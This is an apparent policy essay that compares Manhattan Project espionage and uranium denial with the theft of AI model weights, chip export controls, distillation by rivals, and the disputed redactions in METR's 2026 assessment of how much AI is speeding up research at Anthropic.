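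Stealing a model's weights differs from stealing a bomb design because the weights are the finished product. Fuchs gave Moscow a description of a bomb, and Soviet industry then took four years to produce the plutonium. A thief who has a model's weights does not need to train the model. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos.

His comparison leaves out two limits on the value of stolen weights. First, they are useless without chips to run them. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did, but serving millions of users takes a great many. So many would also be needed in Aschenbrenner's worst case, in which China steals a model that can do AI research by itself and uses huge numbers of copies to develop its successor. Second, weights go out of date. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe would not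 help China much, and anyone can now download better models for free. A thief would therefore have to keep stealing new weights or learn to make the next model.

Keeping weights from a determined government would still be very hard. Aschenbrenner says it would take data centres cut off from outside networks, strict vetting and constant test attacks by the National Security Agency, and that companies could not manage this without the government. He calls a RAND study of weight security the best public guide. In 2024 Google DeepMind rated its own protection at level 0 on a scale where level 4 might stop the most capable states. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* also begins with Los Alamos, and argues that the task would require unprecedented security.

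The bomb design leaked from Los Alamos despite its walls, censors and cover stories. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* attributes this to three causes: several agencies shared the work of catching spies, the project could not be choosy about talent in wartime, and its leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about stopping espionage. AI companies depend just as much on scarce talent. Aschenbrenner is more hopeful, because only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of any one breakthrough. He points to trading firms that keep secrets an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation. But Fuchs would have been among those dozens, because he had helped to develop the implosion bomb.

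A company that sells access to its model has a further problem, because rivals can query the model and train on its answers, whereas the Soviet Union could learn very little about how to build a bomb from watching one explode. A government can try to prevent this. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic shut off access to them, as Mike Masnick reported on the website Techdirt. Fable 5 had been on sale for little more than a week. American agencies later alleged that Moonshot had used data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which was out by July. If they are right, Moonshot did so within weeks of Fable 5's release.

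### Chips and uranium

Groves tried to keep uranium from the Soviet Union, and since October 2022 the US government has tried to keep advanced AI chips from China. Both policies are based on the assumption that denying materials can delay a country that has the knowledge.

Advanced chips are easier to control at the source than uranium. Soviet prospectors found large uranium deposits within a year or so of starting to look, and Ord notes that low-grade ore is common enough to make lasting control impossible. Most advanced chips come from TSMC's factories, which rely on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Export controls keep those machines from China.

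China can still make do with worse chips. Huawei designs AI chips that Chinese factories produce on older equipment, and developers can do the same work as with better chips by using more of them and more electricity. The Soviet Union similarly mined very poor ore in Central Asia, whatever the cost. That approach worked for a bomb, which needed a fixed amount of material, but it is less certain to work against rivals who keep buying better chips.

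Chips are also harder to control than uranium once made. A production reactor used up its uranium in months, while a chip can train one model after another for years. Chips are small enough to smuggle, and a developer can rent them in another country without importing anything. DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the American limits and which Washington banned only a year later. In July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot of using banned chips. The US has also loosened some controls, which *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of how Aschenbrenner's forecasts have fared, lists among the developments he did not expect. China's progress under these rules is therefore weak evidence of what a tight embargo would do.

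Aschenbrenner's own figures give a rough idea of how much time the controls might cost. He guessed that they made computing about three times as expensive for Chinese developers. He also estimated that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times. If a follower has k times less computing than the leader but improves its methods just as fast, then

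delay in years = log₁₀(k) / 0.5.

For k = 3, the delay is about 11 months. Aschenbrenner thought algorithmic secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing, equivalent to a delay of two to four years by the same formula. This is why he ranked secrets above chip controls.

The lags measured so far are closer to the estimate for chips. That could mean that the secrets leaked, that Chinese researchers found their own equivalents, or that Aschenbrenner overestimated the secrets' value. The figures are consistent with all three explanations. They also depend on the assumption that a developer can improve its methods without much computing, which is doubtful because researchers have to test their ideas on chips. If AI takes over more of the thinking and programming, the number of experiments a company can run may become the main limit, which would make chips more like plutonium than they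 are now.

### What a lag of months means

The Soviet Union had a fixed target, because testing a bomb would end the American monopoly even though the United States had far more bombs. AI has no such target, so a follower that matches last year's best model is still behind this year's.

A follower may also get faster with practice. By Ord's dates, the first Soviet atomic bomb came four years after the American one. The Soviet Union tested a weapon that used fusion in 1953, one year after the United States, although most of the Soviet weapon's energy came from fission. It tested its first true hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the United States. By then it had the reactors, laboratories and people it needed. Chinese AI developers similarly have more to build on with each model.

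Aschenbrenner thinks secrecy is worth the trouble because of the lead it could preserve. He argues that a lead of one to two years would give American developers time to make very powerful AI safe, while one to two months would not. Ord shares this worry but advises against counting on any lead. The record since 2024 supports Ord's advice. American developers may be able to lengthen their lead with better security, but a plan that depends on a two-year lead looks unwise when the public evidence suggests a gap of months.

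A gap of months could still come to matter more. If the leader doubles its speed and the follower stays six months behind, the follower will lack what used to be a year's progress. Something like this may be happening at Anthropic.

### The evidence METR could not publish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 estimating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the study, which drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

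Readers cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential information it was removing "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where the redactions mattered, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

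The Soviet case gives Anthropic's reason some support. The spies' most useful report was probably about an obstacle, the spontaneous fission that ruled out the simpler bomb design for plutonium. A rival that learned which obstacles Anthropic had met, and which it had overcome, could avoid some failures of its own. It would have the chips and researchers to use the information immediately.

But the main finding was published, so every developer now knows that an outside evaluator believes AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at a leading company. A rival that had doubted whether to invest in automated research has less reason to hesitate. Like Groves, Anthropic released the outline and kept the details secret. The redactions can slow rivals that are already trying to automate research, but they cannot undo the encouragement that the published finding gives.

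The missing evidence matters to the public because readers cannot tell from the published evidence whether the speed-up was slight or nearly threefold. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including all developers' models gave 1.4. It is reasonable to trust METR, since it took no payment from Anthropic, but METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

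An episode from August shows how much a public summary can lose. Anthropic's published risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), an unpublished version was less certain, putting the central estimate just below two and calling it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The published and unpublished estimates were numerically close, but they gave quite different impressions of whether a limit was near.

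A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full report, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, called the missing information "highly commercially sensitive" and useful to other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and said the company was still assessing this trade-off.

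The refusal is hard to judge because a company that sincerely feared a faster race would withhold this information, and so would one that only wanted to protect its lead. Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns about AI companies putting competition before public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. In the United States, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as a condition of getting any report at all, but urged Congress to subpoena the full version.

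It is hard to justify refusing Byrne's request on security grounds alone, because a few legislators reading under supervision would add little to the risk from the employees who already know the secrets. The Manhattan Project is a warning, because its secrecy kept most members of Congress from learning of it until after Hiroshima but did not stop Stalin from receiving reports on it for years before then.

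Publication is a harder question because rivals can read anything the public can. But if followers are only months behind, most of what could help them in November 2026 should be of little use to them a year or so later. Anthropic could therefore agree to publish the redacted passages after a fixed delay. The public would still get them too late to influence decisions made in the meantime, so delayed publication would work best alongside confidential access for legislators or a regulator.
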